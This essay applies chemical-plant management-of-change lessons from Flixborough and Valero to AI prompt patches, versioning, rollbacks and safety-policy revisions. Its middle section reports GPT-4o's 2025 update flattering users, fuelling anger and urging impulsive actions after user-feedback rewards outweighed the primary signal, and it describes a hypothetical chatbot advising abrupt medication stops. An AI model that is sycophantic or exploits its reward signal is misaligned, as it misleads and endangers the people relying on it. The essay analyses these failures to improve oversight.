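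The openings were 28 inches wide, but the widest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches. Staff calculated that this pipe could carry the flow and, if straight, hold the pressure. But the openings were at different heights, so they then had to weld three lengths into a dog-leg, which they bolted between two bellows, the flexible joints that let pipework expand as it heats. At working pressure, the bellows were under a thrust of about 38 tonnes. Because the pipe was bent, this thrust produced a turning force that tended to buckle the pipe at its joints and pushed the bellows sideways, a load that bellows of this kind can't take.

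Nobody at Nypro calculated any of this. The only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor. The engineers didn't consult the British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide, which warned clearly against putting two bellows out of line in one pipe without proper support. The area engineer sketched suitable supports, but nobody built them and he didn't insist. For the next two months the pipe rested on scaffold poles that were meant to hold it during assembly and were probably adequate for that.

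Before the restart, staff filled the system with nitrogen at about 128 psi to look for leaks. The safety valves opened only at about 156 psi, so the pressure in the pipe could rise above any level at which it had been tested. A strength test to the British Standard would have used a pressure above 156 psi. The inquiry concluded that such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and so prevented the disaster. The section was running again by 4 a.m. on April 1, four days after the meeting.

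The pipe gave no trouble until Saturday, June 1, when it ruptured as the plant was restarting after other repairs. The escaping cyclohexane formed a cloud that exploded with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaged 1,821 houses. Many more people would have been at work on a weekday. The National Archives' *Flixborough, 1 June 1974* notes that engineers have since proposed other theories of the cause. The inquiry examined and rejected a theory that a smaller pipe broke first. The dispute doesn't change the finding that Nypro had installed a pipe of unknown strength.

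The works engineer had left early that year, and Nypro had not yet found a successor. A colleague with an electrical qualification was coordinating the department, a job the inquiry said nobody should have asked him to do, "even for a short while". The two most senior managers were chemical engineers with no mechanical training. Nypro had told its engineers they could call on a man named Hughes, who worked for a subsidiary of the National Coal Board, which part-owned Nypro. Hughes testified that, if asked, he would have kept the plant shut until someone had inspected the other reactors and explained the crack. The inquiry believed that during the delay staff would have recognized at least some of the problems with the pipe.

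It also concluded that no one had knowingly taken a risk, and that they had missed the danger because they wanted to resume production.

A time limit shortens people's exposure to a hazard without reducing the hazard. The bypass could have failed on its first day, so an expiry date wouldn't have made it safe. The inquiry therefore recommended that plants design, build, test and maintain any modification to the same standards as the original equipment. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, considers management of change the most widely recognized development from the inquiry's report.

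Before the reactor cracked, staff had sprayed it with cooling water to dilute a small leak, and nitrates in the water corroded the steel. In *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*, Mundy (2024), a process engineer at BP, describes the spraying as another change that nobody recognized as one. He isn't sure that a review would have caught the danger, because spotting it might have taken both a chemist and a corrosion specialist.

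### The Valero refinery

A formal approval given in a hurry can also go wrong, as in an accident at Valero's refinery in Meraux, Louisiana. Shortly after midnight on April 10, 2020, following a heavy rainstorm, operators found that an emergency relief valve had stuck open and was sending flammable gas to the flare, where the refinery burns off excess gas. Two managers telephoned the complex manager, who gave verbal approval to "reseat" the valve. At Valero this meant gradually closing an isolation valve on the inlet side until the pressure fell and the relief valve shut, then reopening the isolation valve. The managers on site documented the approval through the refinery's MOC process for isolating a safety device.

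The crew then raised safety concerns about reaching either of the two inlet valves, so they decided to close a valve on the outlet side. The inlet valves could withstand 2,470 psi. The outlet valve was rated for 275 psi, which was enough while gas passed freely through it to the flare. But as it closed, pressure built up behind it toward the 2,100 psi on the other side of the relief valve, more than seven times the outlet valve's rating. The outlet valve failed when it was about 90 percent shut. The gas exploded, seriously injuring an operator and causing about $5.15 million in damage.

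CSB gives the probable cause as the closing of the outlet valve instead of an inlet valve. It doesn't mention the MOC process in that finding, and it doesn't conclude that MOC failed or that the form was a rubber stamp. It also doesn't say whether the form named a valve or what analysis went with it. The account does establish that management approved one job and the crew did another, and that nobody recognized the hazard of the substitution. The crew had a good reason to switch, because they were trying to avoid a different danger. But an approval for an urgent job should cover a stated method, and a crew that can't use that method should have to call again. The second call could have been short, because the question was whether a valve rated at 275 psi could hold back 2,100 psi.

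### An emergency route for prompt patches

A system prompt is the obvious place for an urgent fix because an edit takes effect on the next request. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt over a weekend in 2025, after the model had become too flattering. Like the Flixborough bypass, such a patch is quick to install and works around a fault without fixing it. The fault is usually in the model, and people are under less pressure to find its cause once the patch seems to work. Other models trained on the same data may have the same fault, like the five reactors nobody inspected at Flixborough. A patch to one product's prompt also does nothing for customers who write their own prompts.

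Suppose a health chatbot starts telling people on a Friday night, after a model update, that they can stop taking antidepressants abruptly, which can cause severe withdrawal symptoms. An engineer proposes adding the instruction "Never tell a user to stop taking a medicine." The CCPS variance record for this change would fit on one screen.

| Item | Entry for the patch |
|---|---|
| Deviation | The exact line, and the products and models that will receive it |
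| Reason | The new model gave the dangerous advice in 12 of 100 test conversations |
| Hazards | Someone whose throat is swelling after a dose of penicillin may not be told to stop taking it |
| Controls | The tests described below; a clinician reads a sample of live answers every few hours |
| Duration | 14 days |
| Approval | The safety lead on call, by name |

Filling in the third row would probably have led the engineer to add an exception for severe reactions to the patch. The approver would then have needed to see the new wording, for the same reason that the Valero crew should have called back.

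The company has to name the approver before the emergency. Mundy observes that plants run around the clock, often without full engineering support at night and on weekends, and that an emergency process is safe only if someone competent to decide is always available. AI products also run all night, and people edit them at night, as xAI found with Grok. A rota should therefore list a deputy for every shift, with enough knowledge to spot a bad patch and enough authority to refuse it, both of which Nypro's stand-in lacked. The release software should page the approver automatically, because an emergency contact is of little use if nobody thinks to call them.

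The minimum tests should check whether the patch stops the fault, whether it spoils answers to similar requests where the opposite advice is right, and whether the product still passes the company's standing safety tests. About 300 requests would be enough for each of the first two checks. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent requests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so a clean result makes a rate above 1 percent unlikely. That is a strong reason to replace a prompt that fails 12 percent of the time, though it is weak assurance for a permanent change to medical advice. The tests can run in parallel and finish in minutes if someone has written most of them beforehand.

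An automatic expiry date needs careful design because removing a patch is also a change. If the line disappears at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and the model still has the fault, the dangerous advice comes back. The date should fall in working hours, and a day earlier the software should run the tests with the line removed. If the tests show that the fault has gone, the line can expire. Otherwise, the reviewers and the approver may together grant one extension, as at Mosaic, after which the line needs full approval as a permanent part of the prompt. If nobody responds, the software can keep the patch in place but block every other edit to that prompt until somebody does, so that someone quickly takes responsibility for it. Two weeks is a reasonable starting point for the expiry period, while six months would be too long because the prompt, the model or both may have changed several times by then.

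The full review comes next. Mundy says that plants with an emergency process carry it out "at the first opportunity", which for the chatbot would be Monday. The reviewers go through the five matters as if the patch were new, but they can also use the weekend's live answers. They ask why the model gave the advice and which other products use it. OSHA's *Management of Change System Guidelines*, a summary of CCPS advice, accepts marked-up temporary documents at startup if the plant sets a deadline for the formal version, such as 90 days. An AI company could do the formal update the same week.

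### Whether review delays urgent fixes

Checking a change leaves users exposed to the original fault for longer. Three industrial accidents partly answer this objection, because they suggest that people often feel an urgency that the hazard doesn't justify. CSB found that neither the fire at Equilon nor the explosion at CONDEA Vista "involved emergencies that required rapid decision making", and that in both cases there was time to look into the circumstances more thoroughly. The same was true at Flixborough, where the plant was already shut down and depressurized when the managers met, and waiting would have meant lost production.

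But CSB picked its two cases to teach a lesson about managing change, so we can't tell from them how often a change that seems urgent isn't. They also differ from the chatbot case because a blocked reactor may do no harm for days if nobody touches it, while a faulty chatbot harms people for as long as it answers them.

An AI company can often give its engineers the time that the managers at Flixborough had by putting the product into a safe state first. The chatbot could decline questions about stopping medicines and refer people to a pharmacist, using a message that the company wrote and tested months earlier. Users would lose that feature for an evening. Some products have no safe state, though, because people depend on them for the answers that have gone wrong.

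When a live fault is causing harm, the company has to weigh the harm of waiting against the harm of a bad patch. In an invented example, a fault produces 200 dangerous answers an hour, and one hurried patch in 20 introduces an equally bad fault that nobody notices for three days. That new fault would produce 14,400 dangerous answers, so releasing a patch untested adds an expected 720. A half-hour test that catches half of the bad patches would prevent 360 of these, while the delay would allow 100 more from the original fault. A two-day review before release would allow 9,600 and prevent 720 at most. The figures could change a good deal without changing the ranking of the three options. If the other figures stay the same, the short test is worth running as long as more than about one hurried patch in 72 would introduce such a fault. The two-day review belongs after the release.

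People will use the emergency route for edits that aren't urgent, particularly if the normal route is slow. Mundy warns that an inefficient process can delay safety improvements and tempt people to bypass it. CCPS's *MOC の基本原則* (2024), a Japanese edition of its guidance, lists sparing use of emergency MOC as its fourth basic principle. Mundy suggests tracking how many temporary changes are in place and how many are overdue, and an AI company could also track the share of prompt edits that take the emergency route. If that share reached a quarter, the most likely explanation would be that ordinary approval takes too long, and tightening the emergency rules would only push people toward editing the prompt without any approval.

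## Versions, records and rollback

Suppose the health chatbot gets its Friday-night patch, and three weeks later a pharmacist complains that it gave one of her customers dangerous advice at 9:40 on the evening after the patch. The company can't explain the answer until it knows what was running then. If the patch is at fault, the company also needs a copy of the previous version.

Most software teams already have some of the tools they need to track and reverse changes. Version control is software that stores every saved state of a text, with the author and date of each edit, so that people can compare two versions or restore an old one. A changelog is a list of changes written for people to read, ideally with reasons. Traceability is the ability to tell which text, model and test results applied at a given moment. A company with version control and a careful changelog still lacks traceability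 if it doesn't know which version was live, for which users, or on which model.

### Keeping the record accurate

Much of a chemical plant's record consists of drawings, and people rely on them for their safety. Suppose a crew fits a bypass pipe around a pump and nobody adds it to the diagram. A year later, another crew has to open the line beyond the pump. They close the valve shown on the diagram, assume the line is empty, and start loosening bolts while liquid still reaches the line through the bypass.

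The only drawing of the bypass at Flixborough was in chalk, so an engineer who had doubts about the bypass in May would probably have had to go and measure it. OSHA requires employers to update their records after a change and to certify every year that their operating procedures are current and accurate.

An AI company has an easier job because its release software can write the record automatically. An entry for the chatbot might look like this:

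| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Text | Prompt version 212, with its hash |
| Model | The dated snapshot, by its full name |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, tools, safety filters |
| Audience | All users in the US; half of those in Canada, as an experiment |
| Live | Saturday 00:52 to the following Thursday 10:15 |
| Tests | Results for this text on this model, with the versions of the test set and the grader |
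| Approval | The change form and the approver's name |

Version control supplies only the text. The company also needs the other rows because the same prompt can behave differently on another model and scores from different graders aren't comparable.

A model's name alone may not identify which model was used. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers, the company pointed the name "chat-latest" to a new model on November 24, 2026, and will keep doing this regularly. A developer who logs only "chat-latest" has to use OpenAI's dates to work out which model answered a customer on November 20, and can no longer run that model under the same name. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 models for live products and suggests "chat-latest" for testing.

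### Public archives

OpenAI keeps a good public archive of its Model Spec. It published a first draft on May 8, 2024, with the post *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). When it released the second version on February 12, 2025, with *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), it put the source text on GitHub and said it would regularly publish new versions there. OpenAI also stores a web copy of each released version on GitHub, starting with the second. The web address of the October 2026 revision includes the date OpenAI gave it, so a link to it will still lead to the same text after the next revision.

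With an archive like this, an outsider can reconstruct the history of a single rule. For instance, the rule on controlling side effects entered the Spec on September 12, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. It was at root level that October, and OpenAI lowered it to user level a year later. The September update also renamed the top authority level from "Platform" to "Root" and placed it above "System", which previously had equal authority. Without knowing this, someone reading a test from early 2025 about "platform" rules will look for a level that no longer exists.

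The reasons for changes are harder to recover than the wording. OpenAI decided in February 2025 not to write a blog post for every update, and its release notes often cover a small edit in no more than a phrase. The notes also don't list which version of the Spec OpenAI used to train each model.

Anthropic's constitution has a thinner public record. Askell and colleagues dated it only "January 2026", so a correction made later that month could carry the same date. Anthropic promised to keep an up-to-date version on its website, according to TechInformed, a technology news site, but that promise doesn't cover the versions it replaces. Anthropic waived its copyright, so anyone may keep an archive. The constitution applies to Claude's "mainline, general-purpose models", as Mor and colleagues note, so users of a specialized Claude model can't assume that it applies to theirs.

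Anthropic has logged changes to the default system prompts of its web and phone apps since 2024, when Alex Albert, who ran its developer relations, announced the log, as Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* reports. But according to the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. Anthropic had not mentioned this on the page a month earlier, so anyone who had used the published prompt to explain an odd answer from a chat with web search was reading the wrong one and had no way to know. The page also doesn't mention Claude Code, where the length limits caused trouble in April.

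Outsiders fill some of these gaps. Ásgeir Thor Johnson collects Anthropic's prompts in a GitHub repository where people can follow the changes, according to the technical publisher O'Reilly. The O'Reilly writer wondered what software Anthropic uses to manage versions, and whether it ships urgent fixes one at a time or in batches. Readers can't learn either from an outsider's collection, and its dates show when someone obtained a prompt rather than when it went live.

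No settled standard exists for judging either company. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on writing specifications and proposed some.

### A specification ahead of its model

Even a perfect archive of a specification wouldn't show what a company had taught its models. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec about zero to three months ahead of how its models behave. The Spec includes both rules the models already follow and rules the company has concrete plans to implement soon. OpenAI doesn't mention marking which rules are which.

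OpenAI said at the time of the October 2026 revision that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text and that it was exploring new training methods to help them internalize it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Reuters. The lag for this revision may therefore be longer than three months.

Engineers distinguish between design drawings, which show what they intend to build, and "as-built" drawings, which show what is actually there. A worker who confused them might look for a shutoff valve that was never installed. The Model Spec is closer to a design drawing, and OpenAI is open about this. But OpenAI also wants the Spec to help people tell a bug from a feature, which is difficult when training lags behind the Spec. If a user catches GPT breaking a rule in November 2026, the training may have failed, or OpenAI may not have trained the model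 on that rule yet. OpenAI treats behavior it taught by accident as a serious bug, whereas a new rule only requires waiting for training to catch up.

A short status line in each section would help, such as "in our main models since June" or "in training". OpenAI already scores its models' compliance section by section, so it has some of the information it would need to write these lines.

When training accidentally teaches a model something inconsistent with the Spec, OpenAI adjusts either the model's behavior or the Spec. Changing the Spec makes it accurate again, but someone still has to decide whether the behavior is acceptable. A changelog should therefore distinguish between rules that OpenAI chose and rules that it rewrote to match what the model was doing.

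### How developers record prompt edits

Companies rarely let outsiders see how they record changes to their prompts, so the best available evidence comes from open-source software, whose developers work in public. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) studied prompts written into programs on GitHub. They started with an existing collection from 20,598 Python projects and kept the projects with at least 50 stars (a mark of popularity), ten contributors and six months of active development. By comparing successive versions of each file up to August 1, 2024, they found 1,262 changed prompts in 243 projects.

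All these projects used version control, which preserved the old wording, but the reasons for changing it were often lost. Developers write a short message with each set of changes they save, called a commit. Of the 931 messages in the study, 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt. Of those, 142 were as vague as "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts", and only 62, fewer than 7% of the 931, gave any specifics.

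One likely explanation is that most prompt edits are part of a larger change. The researchers classed 59.7% of the commits as work on new features, where the message naturally describes the feature. (This figure is rough, because a language model did the sorting, and the researchers put the accuracy of the best comparable methods at 51%.) If a prompt edit and 300 lines of new code are in the same commit, undoing the commit to restore the old prompt also removes the code. Saving each prompt edit as its own commit takes a few seconds and avoids this.

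Tafreshipour and colleagues also looked for edits that made a prompt contradict itself. A language model flagged 205 candidates, and two researchers confirmed 15. In one, a developer reduced the number of lines of code to write at a time from 400 to 150, but left a later line asking for "the next 400 lines". Fifteen is a small share of the 1,262 edits, though the model may have missed others.

The most discouraging result is that only seven of 101 projects with documented edits had test cases or sample inputs that let the researchers run the prompts from before and after an edit and see whether it had worked. The other 94 had recorded what they changed but had no ready way to show its effect. The model's answers changed as intended in four of the seven, didn't change in two, and changed in a way the developer hadn't asked for in one. Seven cases are too few to support a failure rate.

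These were open-source projects in one programming language, and the data end in mid-2024. A large AI company probably keeps better records of its main prompts than these projects did, but its records of the dozens of minor prompts inside its tools may be no better.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found within days that the model had become sycophantic, and restored the earlier version. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account.

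| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | All users have it |
| Sunday, April 27 | After two days of monitoring, the problem is clear; late that night, OpenAI patches the system prompt |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its fuller account |

The update combined several training changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

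During the reinforcement learning stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

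Some invented numbers show how changes that are harmless alone can do this together. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. Users' thumbs score the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If w is the weight on the primary signal and 1 − w the weight on thumbs, the total rewards are:

candid = 0.8w + 0.5(1 − w)

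flattering = 0.5w + 0.9(1 − w)

Training favors the candid answer as long as w is above about 0.57. Suppose w starts at 1 and each of three changes lowers it by 0.15. Any one change leaves w at 0.85, and any two leave it at 0.70, so training still favors the candid answer. With all three, w is 0.55, and training starts to favor flattery. Testing the changes one at a time or in pairs would not have revealed this.

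OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, and its behavioral evals generally looked good. None of its launch evals measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The safety evals that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Engineers in other fields keep a traceability matrix, a table that lists each requirement next to the test that checks it. A matrix for the Model Spec would have shown that sycophancy had no test.

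OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it, but this was weaker evidence than it looked. The test relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on those ratings. If people reward flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the test.

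Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said that this one's behavior felt slightly off. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and sycophancy didn't come up explicitly. OpenAI gave the favorable numbers more weight than these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting automated tests over its testers. He is right about this launch, but the testers' warning that the model seemed "slightly off" is hard to act on, and a company that held back every update for that reason would release very few. OpenAI could have asked the testers for the conversations that had bothered them and written a test from those. That might have taken two days, and someone reading a few dozen of these conversations together might have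 seen what they had in common.

A slower staged rollout might have reduced the harm, since the update went from its first users to everyone in about a day. But it would have helped only if staff had read conversations or complaints between stages. The A/B test had already given the model to a small group, and the numbers from that group were reassuring.

### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI's later publications, including release notes up to late November 2026, show what happened to some of the promises it made in its two statements.

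| Promise | Public evidence since |
|---|---|
| Block launches over behavior problems, even when the numbers look good | No announced case, though a blocked launch might never become public |
| Test for sycophancy before launch | OpenAI lists sycophancy among its targeted evals, without saying whether a bad result blocks a launch |
| Give more weight to hands-on testing | None either way |
| Offer an opt-in "alpha" test before some launches | None in the release notes for a ChatGPT personality update |
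| Announce even subtle updates | Mostly kept |
| Explain the known limitations of each update | Kept for a voice update in June 2025; the style updates of 2026 list improvements and no known faults |
| Let users choose among default personalities | Kept; by January 2026 users could pick a style and adjust its warmth |

OpenAI's release notes have improved. In August 2024 it described a GPT-4o update as "bug fixes and performance improvements" and admitted that it couldn't yet say exactly how the answers differed. In March 2026 it told users that it had cut back on teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which is specific enough for anyone to check.

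In June 2025, OpenAI also withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The version was supposed to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. Such monitoring is better than waiting for complaints, though it works only for faults it is set up to detect.

Another error took longer to correct. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times of GPT-5.2 and accidentally shortened Extended too, the setting for people who want the model to think longer. It restored Extended 25 days later, on February 4. A note with that date described both the intended change and the error, neither of which appears in OpenAI's release notes from January. A program that compared the live settings with the approved ones each night would have found the error by January 11.

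A changelog also needs version control, because dated entries can be edited later. OpenAI's April 29, 2025, note on the GPT-4o rollback links to the full explanation, which OpenAI published on May 2, so someone must have edited the note after its date. The edit helped readers, but the note doesn't mention it, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that users had the full explanation on April 29.

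In October 2026, OpenAI again updated a model to reduce sycophancy, this time GPT-6, according to Releasebot. OpenAI's newer evals may be catching the problem, or the model may have been released with it. The release note is too short to tell.

### How far each kind of text can be reversed

Users are exposed to a bad change for as long as the company takes to notice it, decide what to do, and restore the old version. Only the restoration time depends on the kind of text.

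| What changed | How to undo it | Likely time | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Restore the old text | Minutes | Conversations that began under the new text |
| Model weights | Send users to a stored earlier model | About 24 hours for GPT-4o | Copies that other people have downloaded |
| Specification already used in training | Restore the text, then retrain the model or return to older weights | Minutes for the text; a day to several months for the behavior | Training examples that staff produced from the new text |
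| Published policy | Restore the text and announce it | Minutes, once the company has decided | Decisions that staff made under the new text |

Noticing the fault takes up nearly all of the time needed to correct a prompt. Anthropic could have removed the line on message length from its prompt within minutes, but the line stayed live for four days.

Weights take longer to roll back because the company has to load the old model onto its servers and move users across without overloading them. OpenAI says the GPT-4o rollback took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The Sunday-night patch was a stopgap until the rollback finished. A company can roll back only a model that runs on its own servers. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and it cannot recall those copies.

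A specification is the hardest of these to reverse, because restoring the old document does not change the model. If the company goes back to older weights, it loses everything else it has taught the model since. Retraining may take as long as the original edit took to reach the model, which is up to about three months at OpenAI. In the meantime, the company can add an instruction to the system prompt.

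Anthropic would have a further difficulty, because it uses its constitution to generate training text and to rank answers. To undo one sentence thoroughly, it would have to find the examples that the sentence influenced and remove or replace them. That is feasible only if every example is labeled with the version of the constitution that produced it. The software can add this label with almost no effort when it creates the example, but nobody could reliably add it a year later.

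A company can easily restore the text of an earlier policy, but doing so does not recall models released under the later one. If it loosens a threshold in March, releases a model under it in April and restores the old threshold in May, people will still have the model.

### Why a rollback is itself a change

A previous version that worked last week may not be safe to restore when something goes wrong, because the prompt, tools or users may have changed since then. OSHA advises repeating the MOC procedure when a temporary change ends, and that advice applies to rollbacks too.

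With GPT-4o, for example, OpenAI added instructions on Sunday night to curb the model's flattery, then on Monday began replacing the model with an older version that flattered less. If the instructions stayed, the older version was running with a prompt written for the newer one, and might have become needlessly blunt. OpenAI doesn't say whether it removed them. Its first statement said it planned to refine its system prompts against sycophancy, so some such instructions probably remained.

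A rollback also removes whatever was good in the update. OpenAI had announced on April 25 that the new GPT-4o was better at deciding when to save memories and at solving problems in science and mathematics. Users lost those improvements along with the flattery. Rolling back a larger update could also remove a security fix and reopen a vulnerability that attackers already know about.

A rollback needs a quick review. Reviewers can check what has changed around the old version since it was last live, and run the standing safety tests on the exact combination that will go live. If nothing has changed, the rollback is a replacement in kind. The team could do much of this work before launch, when nobody is in a hurry, by naming the version to return to on each change form and testing the rollback.

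To roll back, the team must also still have the old weights and prompt, the code that assembles the prompt, the tool descriptions, the settings and the filters. It needs the old test results to check that the restored version behaves as it used to, and enough free servers to run it. Anthropic's change to reasoning effort lasted 34 days, so a company that deleted old versions after 30 days would have lost the old version before the change was reversed. Keeping everything for six months seems prudent, and prompts are small enough to keep forever.

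Developers who rent a model have less control over rollback. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* lists 18 models that the company planned to shut down for outside developers on July 23, 2026, and five more for October 23. OpenAI also retires models from its own products. It launched GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on July 9, 2026, and plans to remove it from ordinary chats on December 23. A developer who discovers in January that a new model handles refunds badly may be unable to return to the old one. The practical substitute for rollback is to keep a second current model tested and ready, preferably from another company.

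### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback protects future users but doesn't undo harm that the withdrawn version has already caused. OpenAI acknowledged in its account that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Restoring the old version on Tuesday would not have helped someone who had quit a job or confronted a relative that weekend with the model's encouragement. Agents can do more direct damage, such as deleting files, and restoring an earlier prompt doesn't recover those files.

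A rollback may also leave traces of the withdrawn model inside the product. ChatGPT can save memories from one conversation and use them in later ones, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. A memory saved that weekend, such as a note that the user has a brilliant business idea, could have continued to influence the restored model's answers. OpenAI's account doesn't mention checking for this. The company also collected several days of thumbs-up ratings for flattering answers. Unless its staff labeled those ratings and set them aside, the company could have trained its next model on them.

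Traceability is most useful at this point. If the company knows which users had the faulty version and between what hours, it can delete or review the memories from that period, exclude the ratings from training, and write to the people affected. For the health chatbot, that would mean finding everyone who asked about stopping a medicine on that Friday or Saturday and sending them a correction, which is far more urgent than finding out who approved the patch.

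## Changes to safety policies

A company can check an edited prompt against existing limits, but revising a safety policy changes those limits. Testing current models will not reveal the effect, which appears only when the company releases a more capable model that would have needed stronger safeguards under the old policy.

### Moving a limit

The nearest equivalents to a safety policy change in a plant are altering a safe operating limit and disabling an interlock, a device that stops a process when it passes a limit. Suppose a reactor has written limits of 140 to 160 °C and an interlock that cuts off the steam at 175 °C. Engineers who get permission to run it at 170 °C are taking a risk, but the interlock still protects them if they have misjudged it. If they reset the interlock to 190 °C, they remove that protection from every later decision, including decisions by people who never hear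 about the reset. OSHA counts interlocks among the safety systems an employer must document, so resetting one needs a review. The reviewers would check why 175 °C was chosen, for example to stay below the temperature at which the contents start to break down, and work out how much margin is left.

Engineers can have good or bad reasons for wanting to raise the temperature at which an interlock trips. Operators learn to ignore an interlock that trips every week without cause, so raising the setting may make the plant safer. But engineers may also want the change only because the plant makes more product at the higher temperature. Reviewers can't tell the two requests apart if the form records only the new setting.

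Thresholds in AI safety policies are rarely based on anything as firm as the temperature at which a chemical decomposes, so reviewers need another way to see what a revision does. They could apply the old and new texts to the same cases, such as the company's last few models and those it expects to build next year, and list every decision that would change. Companies often call their edits clarifications, and that is probably accurate if the list is empty.

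### What the companies loosened and tightened

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, recounts that in the first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

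Version 3.0 ended that commitment on February 24, 2026. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem: if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. In the same revision, it began publishing safety roadmaps, with goals it grades itself on, and Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models and may go to outside reviewers.

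Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The table lists the main changes.

| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2 | Defines the threshold for automated AI research by the pace of progress, not by researchers' productivity | Looser, because the threshold is harder to reach |
| 3.2, April 29 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
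| 3.3, May 26 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear from the changelog |
| 3.4, July 8 | Excludes one situation from the threshold for automated AI research | Looser |
| 3.4, July 8 | Gives full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Looser |
| 3.4, July 8 | Lets a Risk Report cover events only up to a date as much as 30 days before publication | Looser |
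| 3.4, July 8 | Requires Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a Risk Report | Tighter, though the previous report already did this |

Anthropic gives reasons for most of these changes. It restricted access to the full reports because some of the information is very sensitive and the company is growing, and it moved the cutoff date so that staff would not have to add last-minute events to a long document. For version 3.3, it explains only that the weapons threshold will "better track the threat model of concern". Readers can't tell from this whether a model now reaches the threshold sooner or later, but Anthropic (2026) includes a marked-up comparison with that version, so they can find out by comparing the two texts.

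OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has changed less often. The current version appears to be the second, dated April 15, 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". Under the new text, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI also removed manipulation from the framework and addresses that risk instead through its terms of service and by monitoring users. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's reasons as a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them.

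*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the added attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, much as a plant rule might require an interlock without requiring anyone to test it. The critique therefore concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

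A year later, harmful manipulation returned as one of four risk categories in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties. OpenAI still calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. The law thus seems to have led OpenAI to restore the category but not the pre-release testing.

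Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which took effect on April 17, mostly tightened the policy. Google added "tracked capability levels", which trigger a proportionate response to significant harm before a model reaches the thresholds for severe harm. It also raised the security it recommends for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, to protect against insiders and capable criminals as well as ordinary thieves. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found that version 3.1 was still the newest in late September.

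The higher security level is only a recommendation. Google can accept a lower one if it judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. Google's framework also has early warnings called alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, Google may move the threshold as part of its response if it finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the real limit. Moving it is reasonable if the warning came much too early, but plant operators would review a new alarm setting as a separate change.

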